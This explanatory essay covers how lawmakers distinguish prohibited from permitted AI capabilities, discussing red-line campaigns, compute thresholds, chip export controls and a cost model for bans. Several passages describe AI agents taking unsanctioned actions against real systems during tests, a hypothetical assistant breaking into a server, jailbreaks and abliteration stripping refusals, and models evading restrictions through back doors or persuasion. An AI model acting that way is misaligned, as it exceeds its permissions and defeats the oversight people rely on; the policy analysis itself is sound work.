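# Drawing lines between prohibited and permitted AI capabilities

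## What it means to prohibit or permit an AI capability

Governments ban some technologies outright and allow others with conditions. Most countries have outlawed anti-personnel landmines, for example, while nearly all let people drive cars if they pass a test and obey the speed limit. In recent years, legislators, scientists and AI companies have begun to sort AI capabilities in a similar way, into those nobody should build, those that need safeguards and those that can go unregulated. Drawing a line here means defining the boundary between forbidden and permitted conduct in words that other people can apply.

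A *red line* is a limit that nobody may cross, whatever the expected benefit. The phrase became a political slogan with the Global Call for AI Red Lines, a petition launched in September 2025. More than 50 organisations and 200 prominent people urged governments to agree on such limits by the end of 2026, according to *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, a post on the OECD's AI policy site.

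Landmines are a comparatively easy case because a landmine is an object with one purpose. Most of the AI systems at issue are general-purpose models, which can do many tasks and which companies build into many products. The same model may be able to tutor a child in algebra and write a computer virus. Inspectors cannot discover the virus-writing ability by looking at the algebra tutor, and its makers may not know about it either.

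### Five things a rule can address

Some AI systems could find and exploit software flaws without human help. Exploiting a flaw means making a program do something its owner never intended, such as reveal a list of passwords. Given the address of a company's server, such a system could probe it for a weakness, write code to take advantage of it and break in. The Future Society's *Defining and Governing Unacceptable AI Risks* (2026), a report on a closed meeting of 76 experts in London, lists systems of this kind among the risks that participants thought unacceptable. Participants worried that these systems can find "zero-day" flaws, which the software's maker has not yet discovered, faster than defenders can respond.

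A legislator who wants to do something about this model has five possible targets.

The *capability* is what the model can do if someone tries to get it to, whether or not anyone does. Our model has the capability from the day its training ends, before it has any customers. It still has the capability behind a filter that refuses requests for hacking, since a cleverly worded request may get past the filter. A failed test is therefore weak evidence that a capability is absent, because the testers may have worded their requests badly. A single success is also weak evidence that the model has the capability, because it may have succeeded by chance or its training data may have included that exact flaw. Only repeated success on unfamiliar programs would establish that the model has the capability.

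*Use* is what a person or organisation does with a system. A bank's security team might run an AI model against the bank's own servers to find vulnerabilities before thieves do, while a criminal gang might run the same model against a hospital's servers and demand a ransom. The model may issue identical commands in both cases, but the purposes differ, and only the bank agreed to have its servers tested.

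*Behaviour* is what a system does in operation, including things nobody asked for. For example, an office assistant built on the model might be told to fetch a report, find that the server requires a password, and break in, even though nobody was using it for hacking. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (Schwab, Naidoo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the UK AI Security Institute and two leading developers disclosed in the summer of 2026 that AI agents had taken unsanctioned action against real systems and people during capability tests. The institute alone counted nineteen such events in ten test runs.

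An *outcome* is a harmful result, however it came about, such as a hospital being unable to read its patient records for a week. An *input* is something that goes into making the system, such as chips, data or *training compute*, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. Regulators use training compute as a *proxy*, an easily measured stand-in for danger, though the arithmetic itself is harmless. California's frontier AI law of 2025, SB 53, defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations. That figure is a *threshold*, the level of a measured quantity at which a rule starts to apply.

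How a rule is enforced depends on what it targets. A rule on inputs mainly requires record-keeping. Schwab and colleagues sort prohibitions by capability, use and outcome. In their scheme, a capability ban requires tests before release, a use ban requires policing the conduct of people and firms, and an outcome ban relies on incident reports and liability after the damage. They preferred this scheme to a split between uses and behaviours because legislatures overwhelmingly regulate the conduct of people and companies, so almost every existing ban would have fallen into one category. The World Economic Forum's *AI red lines*, by the computer scientist Stuart Russell and other members of a council on AI, uses that split and lists breaking into computer systems as a behaviour to rule out. For behaviours, it expects a mixture of design requirements in advance and penalties afterwards.

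Proposals often fail to separate these targets. In March 2024 the International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS), a series of meetings between Chinese and Western scientists, produced a set of red lines in Beijing. The participants included the Turing Award winners Yoshua Bengio, Geoffrey Hinton and Andrew Yao, according to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024). According to IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence*, no AI system "should be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause serious losses. "Should be able" describes a capability, while serious losses are an outcome. If a court read the sentence as a capability ban, the ban would cover the bank's security tool. If the court read it as an outcome ban, a developer could release the model and wait to see whether it caused serious losses. The sentence works well enough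 as a declaration, but a legislator would have to choose between these readings before putting it in a statute.

### From absolute ban to no rule

Having picked a target, the legislator must decide how severely to treat it. Traffic law supplies a familiar instance of each main option.

| Treatment | On the road | For the flaw-finding model |
|---|---|---|
| Absolute ban | Nobody may drive drunk, and no office issues permits for it | Nobody may build or keep such a model |
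| Conditional ban | A driver may not hold a phone at the wheel, except to call for help in an emergency | Nobody may run the model against a system without the owner's consent |
| Licence | A person may drive after passing a test | A firm may run the model after an agency has checked its security |
| Reporting duty | A driver who injures someone must tell the police | A developer may build the model but must tell an agency that it exists |
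| No rule | An owner may paint the car any colour | The developer owes no duty specific to this capability |

An *absolute ban* has no exceptions and no route to authorisation. Many rules that people call bans are *conditional bans*, which have exceptions or apply only if stated elements are present. *Conditional permission* allows an activity if the person carrying it out meets stated duties, such as getting a licence or reporting. Schwab and colleagues also record moratoriums, which are temporary bans.

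Conditional bans and conditional permissions can be worded alike. "No one may drive without a licence" is worded as a ban, but it is a conditional permission. In practice, the two differ in who must act first. A person must satisfy an examiner before driving, and a firm that needs a licence for the flaw-finding model must satisfy an agency before running it. Under the conditional ban in the table, the firm may start at once, and a prosecutor who objects must prove that the owner of the server never consented.

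### Rules, standards, lists and criteria

Lawyers distinguish a *rule*, whose content is fixed in advance, from a *standard*, whose content a judge or official works out afterwards. A speed limit of 50 kilometres an hour is a rule, while a duty to drive with reasonable care is a standard. For the flaw-finding model, a rule might forbid releasing any model that completes more than 30 of 40 specified test break-ins, while a standard might forbid releasing any model that poses an unreasonable danger to computer networks.

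*Rules Versus Standards* (Kaplow, 1992) is the classic economic treatment of the choice between rules and standards. Rules typically cost more to create, because the lawmaker must work out their content in advance. Standards cost more to interpret and apply, because individuals must guess what a standard requires and an adjudicator must then apply it to what they did. People are also more likely to follow a rule when they can find out cheaply how it applies to their plans. Kaplow treats the level of detail as a separate question, since both rules and standards can be simple or elaborate.

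Neither rules nor standards are better in general. A rule works best where many people face the same question repeatedly, as drivers do. Frontier AI doesn't fit that description well, because only a few companies build the most capable models, and a rule that took two years to write may describe last year's technology. But a standard gets its full content only after somebody has acted, which is a problem if the act can't be undone, such as publishing a flaw-finding model for anyone to download.

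A separate choice is between a *list*, which names the items covered, and a *criterion*, which describes a property that any item might have. An agency could list twelve hacking models by name, or cover every model able to break into a specified kind of network. Anyone can check a list, but it omits models released after it was written. A criterion can cover those models too, but someone must decide whether each one meets it. The Chemical Weapons Convention combines the two, with *schedules* (legal lists that sort items into tiers with different restrictions) under a general-purpose criterion that treats any toxic chemical as a weapon unless someone holds it for a permitted purpose.

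A criterion may be a rule or a standard. A rule such as "any model trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations" requires only a count of the operations, while a standard such as "any unreasonably dangerous model" leaves nearly everything to the judgment of whoever applies it.

### Two ways for a line to go wrong

Lawyers call a rule overinclusive if it prohibits harmless things and underinclusive if it misses harmful ones. An absolute ban on models that find software flaws would stop the gang, but it would also take a tool away from the bank's security team and from software makers who want to repair their own products. A ban on models above a compute threshold would miss a smaller model that a developer had trained very well for this task.

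Lowering the threshold covers more harmless models, while raising it misses more dangerous ones. Reducing both errors at once requires a measure that tracks the danger more closely.

Bans on AI capabilities almost inevitably cover some systems that would cause no harm. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (Jackson, Raman et al., 2026) argues that capabilities are sources of risk and not risks in themselves, because harm also depends on what attackers do and how vulnerable their targets are. For example, a model that can find software flaws harms nobody while it is locked in a laboratory. Anyone defending a capability ban must therefore argue that the later steps toward harm are too hard to guard against, so the ban is worth the loss of some harmless or useful systems. That argument is plausible for a model that anyone can copy, but weaker for one that a single firm runs on its own machines.

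Overly broad prohibitions can also harm people. Some participants at the Future Society's meeting wanted strict bans on AI systems for children; others replied that broad restrictions could violate children's rights to free expression and association.

### What makes a line stable

A *stable line* has three properties: consistency (different readers apply it the same way), durability (it still covers what it was meant to cover after technology changes) and resistance (it holds under pressure to cross it). A line can have any two of these without the third.

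Vague rules are hard to enforce consistently. Several company policies and regulatory proposals depend on whether a model gives "meaningful uplift" to someone who wants to make a biological weapon. *Uplift* is how much a system improves a person's chance of completing a harmful task, compared with the tools they already had. The phrase will not go out of date, and almost no one objects to prohibiting help with bioweapons. But Jackson and colleagues observe that it lacks the numbers needed for consistent enforcement. If a model raises a novice's chance of success from one per cent to two, one tester could report that the danger has doubled, and another that the novice still nearly always fails.

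The post on the OECD's site suggests setting one boundary below which a behaviour is definitely acceptable and another above which it is definitely unacceptable, then narrowing the grey area between them case by case. It acknowledges that this is harder for some concepts than for others. Self-replication involves identifiable actions, such as a system copying itself without approval. "Power-seeking" is harder to define, because a system that asks for more computing power to finish an innocent task is also, in a sense, seeking power.

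A compute threshold, by contrast, is highly consistent, because two engineers who count the operations in a training run should get about the same number. It may also face no special political pressure. But it may not be durable. Participants at The Future Society's meeting warned that more efficient algorithms may deliver the same capabilities with much less compute. Dangerous models would then fall below the threshold set in the statute.

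A prohibition can weaken even when its wording is clear and the technology hasn't changed. In 2025, Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland moved to leave the treaty against anti-personnel landmines, citing the threat from Russia, although the definition of a landmine was clear and no new kind of mine had escaped it. For AI, The Future Society's participants expected governments and companies to invoke national security and to claim that superficial human oversight was enough to make a system compliant. A ban on flaw-finding models would invite the national security argument, since intelligence services want such tools.

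The World Economic Forum article lists clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality, a somewhat different set of properties. Clarity helps consistency. Obvious unacceptability probably helps resistance, because people defend a line more readily when a breach would shock them. Universality, which the article defines as a red line applying alike across contexts, places and times, demands more than stability, since a line could hold in one country and not exist next door. The article acknowledges that several of its own examples fall short. What counts as effective advice on weapons of mass destruction depends on what the user already knows, and countries disagree about what counts as discrimination.

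### Who draws the lines

Legislatures draw lines that bind everyone in their territory, and courts enforce them with penalties. The EU's AI Act, for example, prohibits a short list of practices, including social scoring. The Inter-Parliamentary Union, the association of national parliaments, reports that experts think some uses and capabilities may be too dangerous to permit in four areas: cyberattack, help for non-experts with biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and the loss of human control over autonomous systems. Experts can estimate these dangers, but how much danger to accept is a question of values that a legislature has a better claim to answer than a laboratory.

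States agree on shared lines through treaties, and usually set up a body to administer them. Treaties can apply across borders, which matters for software, but they bind only the states that join. Agencies fill in what statutes leave open by keeping lists, issuing licences and deciding what a standard requires. An agency can usually amend a list faster than a parliament can amend a law.

Much of what governments have written about general-purpose AI has no legal force. Schwab and colleagues examined 101 instruments from twenty jurisdictions, not including the United States and China, and found that only 22 per cent of the provisions were in binding law. Three-quarters of the binding instruments did not define general-purpose AI. The definitions were mostly in guidance and strategy papers, where it matters little how precise they are.

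Campaigners propose lines that they cannot enforce. Shortly before a United Nations meeting in Geneva, for example, Global Partners Digital's *Drawing the Line* (2026) called for clear prohibitions on AI systems and uses that pose unacceptable risks to human rights.

AI companies also draw lines for themselves. At a summit in Seoul in 2024, sixteen developers signed voluntary safety commitments, and companies have since published frameworks that name levels of capability at which they would add security or pause deployment. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy and OpenAI's Preparedness Framework are the best known. The people who know the models best write these frameworks, and some of the experts whom The Future Society convened thought that regulators should start by measuring whether companies keep to them. But a company can rewrite its own framework whenever it likes, and its competitors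 don't have to adopt one.

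## Choosing what to regulate: uses, capabilities, behaviours or inputs

An agency that regulates how models are used often learns of a danger only after somebody has misused one. Counting the computing operations used to train a model lets an agency step in before a dangerous model exists, but the earlier it acts, the less it knows about what it is regulating.

### How early each kind of rule can work

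Before training the model that finds and exploits software flaws, its developer has to decide how many chips to use and for how long, so it can tell an agency roughly how many operations the run will take. A rule on inputs lets the agency stop or delay the run at this point. But nobody yet knows how good the model will be at hacking, so the agency has to act on a guess.

A capability rule becomes useful once there is a model to test, even a version saved during training. If testers find that the model reliably breaks into practice networks, the agency can block its release. Blocking release matters most when a developer plans to publish the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, because nobody can recall copies that others have downloaded. A rule that applies only at release does not prevent theft from the laboratory or restrict how the developer uses the model internally.

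Developers can design against some behaviours, and testers can watch for them in simulated offices, but others appear only once the system is in real use. For example, an AI office assistant that breaks into a server to fetch a report may never have encountered a locked server during testing.

Uses come last in time, because a use exists only when somebody does something. A regulator can gain some time by making customers apply for permission or by making the developer monitor their requests. Neither helps against a criminal gang running a private copy on its own machines. However, a ban on uses does not restrict the bank's security team, and police and courts already know how to enforce rules about what people do.

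| Target | What the regulator examines | Earliest moment to act | What the rule may miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input | Planned operations, chips or data | Before training | A small model that is unusually good at hacking |
| Capability | Test results | During or just after training | A skill that testers failed to bring out |
| Behaviour | Design, simulated trials and logs | Before release, in part | An action that only real conditions provoke |
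| Use | What people did with the model | When somebody uses it | A private copy that nobody monitors |
| Outcome | The damage | After the harm | A failed attack that nearly succeeded |

The choice depends largely on whether anyone can repair the harm afterwards. If a landlord uses AI to reject tenants unlawfully, a court can order compensation and the landlord can stop, but a court can do very little about an epidemic. The case for acting early, on inputs or capabilities, is therefore strongest where a single breach could be catastrophic, and weak where breaches are small and frequent and victims can sue.

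### What twenty jurisdictions have prohibited

Lawmakers outside the United States and China have mostly chosen to regulate uses of AI. The best evidence is a count that Schwab and colleagues published in August 2026. Their sample covers 20 "AI middle powers": the European Union, France, Germany, Switzerland and the United Kingdom in Europe; Australia, India, Japan, Singapore, South Korea and Taiwan in Asia and the Pacific; Israel and the United Arab Emirates in the Middle East; Kenya, Nigeria and South Africa in Africa; and Brazil, Canada, Chile and Peru in the Americas. All matter as markets or rule-makers, but none is home to a company that has trained a model above California's threshold of 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

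Five researchers searched official gazettes, statute databases and the websites of ministries and regulators between 8 June and 30 July 2026, using the same search terms everywhere. They included a law, guideline, strategy or bill if it defined general-purpose AI (or a sub-class such as generative AI), or if it responded to a risk specific to such systems. They worked from the full text, much of which AI models helped to extract, and made one record for each section that contained a relevant provision. They classified each prohibition by its target and by its form, such as absolute or conditional. Outside experts checked the findings for every jurisdiction. If a completed search found nothing, the researchers recorded the absence as a result.

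Of the 127 prohibitions identified, 90 address a use, 24 a capability and 13 an outcome. About half of the use prohibitions (roughly 45) are in binding law, compared with a fifth of the capability prohibitions (roughly five). Ten of the capability prohibitions come from the United Arab Emirates, six from Australia and three from India, and all three countries rely heavily on guidance about what people "should" do.

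None of the 127 rules sets a capability threshold at which it takes effect, so a tester would not know what score counts as a breach. For example, a developer could satisfy any one of the rules on loss of human control and still not know whether it had satisfied the others. Emirati ethics documents rule out systems that autonomously hurt or deceive people. New South Wales, an Australian state, asks for limits on self-replication and a real-time kill switch. India's guidelines require human approval for critical actions, while the EU's code of practice for general-purpose models has developers commit not to proceed in certain circumstances.

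Absolute bans are the least likely prohibitions to specify how breaches will be detected. Of the 39 absolute bans, 27 (69 per cent) specify no method, compared with 56 per cent of all 127 prohibitions. Prohibitions that do specify a method usually rely on the regulated party to monitor itself, and only 14 per cent of these identify an outside monitor. Schwab and colleagues explain the pattern by where the bans appear. Absolute bans tend to be in criminal statutes and ethics charters, which depend on complaints and ordinary policing, while conditional bans tend to be in regulatory systems that already have inspectors.

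A law does not always need to say how violations will be detected. Laws against theft seldom explain how the police will find thieves, because people notice when their belongings are gone. Similarly, someone who appears in a fake sexual video can complain about it. But a capability that nobody has used yet has no victims to report it, so if a ban on that capability doesn't provide for tests or inspections, violations may go undetected until they cause harm. The study also records only what the texts contain, and some authorities may be more vigilant than their statutes require.

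The prohibitions are concentrated in areas where countries already had suitable laws, such as criminal law and online safety. The researchers found a single prohibition on helping people make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons, and none on offensive cyber capability. None of the prohibitions in the twenty jurisdictions would make it unlawful to build the flaw-finding model.

The sample omits the two countries where companies build most of the leading models, the United States and China, and so leaves out California's SB 53. The researchers also excluded companies' voluntary commitments, court decisions, and rules on defence and national security, the last partly because governments often don't publish them. They chose the jurisdictions deliberately rather than at random, and they warn against generalising. A country with no frontier developer has little opportunity to inspect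 a model during training, so it is unsurprising that it regulates how people use the finished product. The counts can't be used to predict what legislatures with a frontier developer in their jurisdiction would choose.

### Red lines for uses and for behaviours

Campaigners for international red lines mostly worry about dangers that these countries have not regulated. The *Global Call for AI Red Lines* lists engineered pandemics, large-scale manipulation and mass unemployment among its concerns. Its signatories asked governments for "clear and verifiable" limits that are robustly enforced and build on existing treaties and companies' own commitments. The petition is a few paragraphs long and doesn't propose wording for any limit. According to Schwab and colleagues, the campaign's later workshops converged on six areas: mass manipulation, children's safety, loss of control, weapons of mass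 destruction, offensive cyber capabilities and lethal autonomous weapons.

Supporters of red lines usually divide them into limits on uses and limits on behaviours. *AI governance through global red lines can help prevent unacceptable risks*, the post on the OECD's site, explains the difference with pairs of examples. A red line against using AI for mass surveillance binds the police force or company that would operate the cameras. The matching behavioural red line binds the developer, who must build an AI agent that will not start tracking the neighbours when its owner asks it to keep the house safe. In a similar example from the World Economic Forum article, an agent must not spy through webcams even if spying would help with a legitimate request.

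Both articles treat a behavioural red line as an engineering requirement. The system would have to stay within the line even when users attempt *jailbreaks*, requests worded to get past its safeguards, so a developer could not comply by adding a simple filter to the model's output.

A behavioural red line is still less strict than a ban on a capability. Suppose a model is able to help someone make a pathogen more infectious but refuses every request to do so. It complies with the red line even though it would violate the ban. For a model that runs only on its developer's computers, the difference may not matter much as long as the refusals hold. It matters a great deal for a model with published weights, because users can alter the weights to remove its tendency to refuse, a technique known as *abliteration*. A model that complied when it was released could therefore be helping with the pathogen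 a week later.

Experts at the Seventh Athens Roundtable in London discussed unacceptable applications, capabilities and behaviours. The Future Society sorted their concerns into seven areas, adding human rights and the autonomous control of critical infrastructure to the campaign's six. Some of the red lines they discussed combine targets. One would prohibit the public release of any system with a demonstrated ability to shift people's beliefs on a scale that threatens the autonomy of many users. The capability triggers this rule, but the prohibited act is releasing the model. This is probably a better design for a statute than a ban on the capability alone, because release is something a company does and a court can punish.

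Other proposals from the meeting concern how a system is built and what it can access. Participants discussed outright bans on models that update their own weights in real time, and on giving advanced models access to the hardware that hosts them. An inspector could check compliance with either rule without measuring how capable the model is. Participants also recognised that a capable model might get around such restrictions by finding a back door or persuading a person to act for it.

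The choice of areas affects how much existing law seems relevant. Schwab and colleagues found that 54 per cent of their 127 prohibitions fall within the Roundtable's seven areas, but only 43 per cent within the campaign's six. Most of the difference comes from human rights. Eight of the EU AI Act's prohibitions, including its ban on scraping facial images, fall outside the campaign's six areas, although they belong to the largest set of binding AI prohibitions in the sample.

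These groups' criteria for a red line overlap. The World Economic Forum article lists clarity, obvious unacceptability and universality. The OECD post adds that once officials have defined a line precisely enough to test, developers must show that their systems will not cross it. IDAIS made the same demand in 2024 and suggested that developers use rigorous tests, quantitative guarantees or mathematical proofs. It also wanted governments to register models and training runs above certain compute or capability thresholds.

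According to the OECD post, developers probably cannot prove this for many current language models, because nobody understands the models' inner workings well enough. It defends the requirement by pointing out that nuclear regulators set a maximum probability of failure without first asking whether operators know how to achieve it. If a regulator applied that principle to general-purpose models today, a behavioural red line would in practice ban the models themselves. Some supporters would welcome that result, but it is a much larger decision than forbidding one behaviour, and a legislature ought to make it knowingly.

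### The end-of-2026 deadline

As of early December 2026, governments had not reached the agreement that the Global Call sought. Leaders discussed AI repeatedly that autumn, but they agreed mostly on testing, reporting and further talks.

On 21 September, the President of Finland published *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026), with 22 signatories including the leaders of Germany, Canada, Kenya and Singapore. They called for mandatory testing before deployment and asked UN members to explore an institution that could "convene states when capability thresholds are crossed". They did not define the thresholds, and crossing one would lead to a meeting of states rather than a penalty.

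The next day, President Trump told the General Assembly that his government would have no part in a "globalist scheme" for controlling AI, according to the Global Times' *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026). At a Security Council meeting on 23 September, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed starting more modestly, with narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons (Xinhua, *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI*, 2026). This ban should be relatively easy to accept, but it would prohibit little that is now legal, because the Biological Weapons Convention already forbids its members to develop such weapons by any means.

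The *Statement on RSI 2026* (2026) later urged governments to limit recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems help to build more capable successors. It came from AI Safety Connect and two of the groups behind the Global Call, the French safety centre CeSIA and The Future Society.

The most substantial text of the autumn was the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security, which President Macron's guests agreed on 9 November. The Government of the Netherlands' *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (2026) gives its full wording. The signatories promised a common framework for evaluating frontier models and faster sharing of information about serious incidents. Developers committed to mechanisms for shutting down models within their control, including during training, and acknowledged the risk of abliteration. But the signatories did not limit models' capabilities or name any use to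 prohibit.

The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, as Stanciuc reported in *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call* (2026). Stanciuc counted six countries and ten companies as signatories, while the Dutch government listed nine of each, adding Japan, Sierra Leone and the United Kingdom and leaving out the Japanese company Sakana AI.

Two weeks later, UN Secretary-General António Guterres asked member states to develop a framework for managing AI risks within a year, according to Xinhua's *Guterres calls for multilateral framework to manage AI risks worldwide* (2026). That deadline is almost eleven months after the Global Call's deadline.

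### Counting operations

Legislators who want an early and objective trigger have turned to training compute. A common approximation for language models is

operations ≈ 6 × parameters × training tokens.

Parameters are the adjustable numbers in the model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words in its training data. For each token, training takes about two operations per parameter to make a prediction and about four more to work out how to correct it. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model, released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters, and Meta trained it on about 15.6 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 by 4.05 × 10<sup>11</sup> and 1.56 × 10<sup>13</sup> gives 3.8 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations, a total Meta could have calculated before training began.

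That total is above the European threshold and below the Californian one. The EU AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations has "high-impact capabilities", and so poses systemic risk. Its provider must evaluate the model, including by adversarial testing, and report serious incidents. California's SB 53 uses 10<sup>26</sup>, counting later fine-tuning as well as the original training. Developers of models above that threshold must publish information about each new frontier model and report critical safety incidents, and those with annual revenue above $500 million must also publish a safety framework. President Biden's 2023 executive order also used 10<sup>26</sup>, with a lower threshold of 10<sup>23</sup> for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

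Such thresholds are still unusual. In Schwab and colleagues' sample, seventeen jurisdictions define general-purpose AI or something like it, but only the EU and South Korea use a numerical threshold. The other fifteen rely on a written description, so a company must judge whether its model fits.

Nobody has shown that danger begins at 10<sup>25</sup> or 10<sup>26</sup> operations, and better algorithms keep increasing what a model trained with a given amount of compute can do. *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed to reach a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months between 2012 and 2023. At that rate, a capability that needs 10<sup>26</sup> operations today would need only 10<sup>25</sup> after 3.3 halvings, or about 27 months, and would fall below California's threshold much sooner. The paper's range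 for the halving time is five to fourteen months, so the tenfold reduction could take anywhere from about one and a half to four years. The estimate is also based on how well models predict text, and skill at hacking may improve faster or slower than that.

Training thresholds also do not count the computation a model uses at run time, and a user can often get better results by letting a model reason for longer or try repeatedly. Suppose a small model has a one per cent chance of breaking into a server on each attempt. If the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in 300 is 1 − 0.99<sup>300</sup>, or about 95 per cent. Real attempts often fail for the same reason, so the true gain would be smaller. But repeated attempts suit hacking well, because the attacker can easily tell which one worked.

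Gupta and Reddie (2026), in *The LLM Mirage*, object to compute thresholds more fundamentally, arguing that many military and criminal uses of AI never needed a large model. Ukraine's armed forces, for example, deploy models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest language models, on hardware roughly fourteen times less powerful than an Nvidia H200 chip. They also cite a dataset of Chinese origin for training a model to recognise radar and missile components on American and allied destroyers. They would define weaponisation by what a system can do and what people intend to do with it, and measure that with regularly updated tests.

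These examples are strong evidence against compute as a measure of everything dangerous about AI. They are weaker evidence against the EU and Californian rules, which were written for general-purpose models. A drone's targeting system is a different problem, which a legislature can address in a different law.

The usual defence of compute thresholds is that they only need to select models for closer study. *Training Compute Thresholds* (Heim and Koessler, 2024) recommends using compute as an initial filter and then relying on other evidence, such as capability tests, to decide what a developer must do. Some false alarms are acceptable in such a filter, because a developer whose harmless model is selected loses time and money on tests and paperwork, whereas a ban at the same threshold would prohibit a useful product.

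This defence works less well for the dangerous models that a filter misses, because nobody will be required to examine them. The EU law partly remedies this by letting the European Commission designate a model below 10<sup>25</sup> operations if its capabilities are comparable to those of models above the line. A provider above the line can argue that its model poses no systemic risk. The threshold therefore determines whether the provider or the Commission has to make its case first. Designation still depends on officials noticing the smaller model, so they need some way of finding candidates besides counting operations.

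### Chips built to fit the limit

Companies can also design products to fall just below a published threshold. In October 2022, for example, the US Department of Commerce restricted sales to China of AI chips that had a processing score of at least 4,800 (trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation) and could exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia's A100 met both conditions. Within weeks, Nvidia was offering Chinese customers the A800, which had the same processing power but a connection speed of 400 gigabytes per second. It later sold them the H800, a similarly modified version of its faster H100.

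Slower connections between chips make it harder to train one model across thousands of them, but engineers can partly work around this. Gupta and Reddie note that Chinese companies trained leading models, including DeepSeek-R1 and Tencent's Hunyuan-Large, on chips that complied with the controls.

The Commerce Department closed this gap in October 2023. It dropped the test of connection speed and added one for processing power per unit of chip area, with a lower tier of restrictions starting at a score of 2,400. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores 2,368. Its memory is faster than the H100's, which makes it well suited to running trained models. Nvidia therefore stayed within the law's limit on arithmetic while offering much of what customers wanted. Gina Raimondo, then Commerce Secretary, warned in December 2023 that if a company redesigned a chip around a cut-off, she would restrict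 it the next day, but the government did not require a licence for the H20 until April 2025.

Developers could treat a training threshold in the same way, by stopping at 9 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations or by using a large model to produce training data for a smaller one. The recitals of the EU AI Act cover the second method by counting the computation used to generate synthetic data towards the smaller model's total. Training runs are also harder to check than chips, because anyone who buys a chip can measure its speed, while the records of a training run stay with the company that ran it.

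Governments have also moved the chip limits. In January 2025, the Biden administration issued a framework that extended the controls to many more countries and to the weights of some models. Within four months, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the framework, citing the burden on industry and damage to diplomatic relations. In December 2025, it allowed Nvidia to sell the H200, a far more powerful chip than the H20, to approved customers in China in return for a share of the revenue. Under a January 2026 rule, the Commerce Department reviews licence applications case by case for chips with processing scores below 21,000 and memory bandwidth below a set limit. That score is more than four times the original cut-off.

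Gupta and Reddie blame these reversals on officials' failure to define the harm at issue, "weaponisation". Without a definition, they argue, nobody who wanted to raise the limit had to show that China's armed forces would gain nothing from the change. A clearer definition would have made that question harder to avoid, though an administration determined to sell chips could still have answered it to suit itself.

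## Deciding between a ban and conditional permission

An agency that decides to regulate something can ban it or permit it under conditions. American regulators tried both on lawn darts, a garden game in which players threw heavy, metal-tipped darts at a ring on the grass. From 1970, shops could sell the darts if the box carried a warning and nobody marketed them as toys. Children still found the darts and threw them, and the Consumer Product Safety Commission banned them in 1988. *The AI Red Line Challenge* (Randolph and Rotenberg, 2024) presents the ban as a precedent for AI because the commission acted after just a few deaths instead of waiting for many more.

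Cars kill about 40,000 Americans a year and remain legal, so the number of victims does not settle the question by itself.

### When a ban makes sense

Regulators usually learn how well conditions work by seeing some of them fail. They relied on warnings for lawn darts for eighteen years before banning them. If conditions failed on a model that helps people design pathogens, the first failure could cause a pandemic, and tightening the rules afterwards wouldn't undo it. The risk of severe and irreversible harm therefore favours a ban, but isn't enough to justify one. Governments license nuclear power stations and airliners because engineers can list the ways they fail and add safeguards against each. Jackson and colleagues argue that this doesn't carry over to frontier AI, since general-purpose systems used in open-ended settings can fail in ways that nobody listed. Such unforeseen failures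 make conditions less reliable, but they also make the size of the danger harder to establish.

A ban does more harm when most of the use is legitimate, as it probably would be for the flaw-finding model. A model trained only to design nerve agents would have almost no legitimate use. The Chemical Weapons Convention sorts toxic chemicals partly by how much legitimate use they have.

The loss also depends on what people can use instead. The US Food and Drug Administration banned powdered medical gloves in 2016 because the powder could inflame airways and wounds. The agency had to consider whether a new label would remove the danger, and concluded that it wouldn't. Hospitals could already buy gloves without powder, so patients lost very little. If human testers with ordinary tools could find nearly all the flaws that the AI model finds, banning the model would also cause little loss.

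The number of actors matters most where one breach is enough to cause a disaster. Suppose each developer has a 90 per cent chance of obeying a ban, independently of the others. The chance that all of them obey is 59 per cent with five developers (0.9<sup>5</sup>) and about half of one per cent with fifty. Having few developers therefore makes a ban more likely to hold, but it also makes licensing easier, because an agency can inspect every one.

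Military value mainly affects whether a ban will hold. Governments are much less willing to give up a weapon that wins wars, even if it is just as terrible as one that doesn't. Scharre and Lamberth (2022), in *Artificial Intelligence and Arms Control*, treat military value as the most important influence on whether states want arms control at all. In their comparison, nuclear weapons cause more suffering than chemical weapons, yet the states that have nuclear weapons keep them, while most states have given up chemical weapons.

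Finally, breaches have to be detectable. A government that gives up a weapon wants to know that its rivals have done the same, though this doesn't always require inspectors. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 had no provision for inspection. Scharre and Lamberth suggest this may be because states expected to see one another's battleships under construction. A large training run is also fairly conspicuous because it fills a data centre, but a copy of the finished model fits on a few disks and is easier to hide.

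### A model with numbers

A simple model can combine several of these considerations. Let B be the benefit of an activity, over and above the best substitute, and let c be the cost of meeting the conditions for doing it. Without any rule, the activity carries an expected loss of pL, the probability of a disaster multiplied by the damage. Conditions remove a share r of that loss, while a ban removes a share e and costs k to enforce. The two policies then yield:

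permission = B − c − (1 − r)pL

ban = −(1 − e)pL − k

Subtracting the first from the second shows that a ban is better when

(e − r)pL > B − c + k.

The left side is the extra loss the ban prevents. The right side is the net benefit society gives up, plus the cost of enforcement. Suppose B = 20, c = 2, k = 1 and pL = 100, all in billions of dollars, and r = 0.6. Permission yields 20 − 2 − 40 = −22, and the result of a ban depends on how well it works.

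| Share of risk the ban removes (e) | Permission | Ban | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | −22 | −11 | Ban |
| 0.79 | −22 | −22 | Equal |
| 0.7 | −22 | −31 | Permission |

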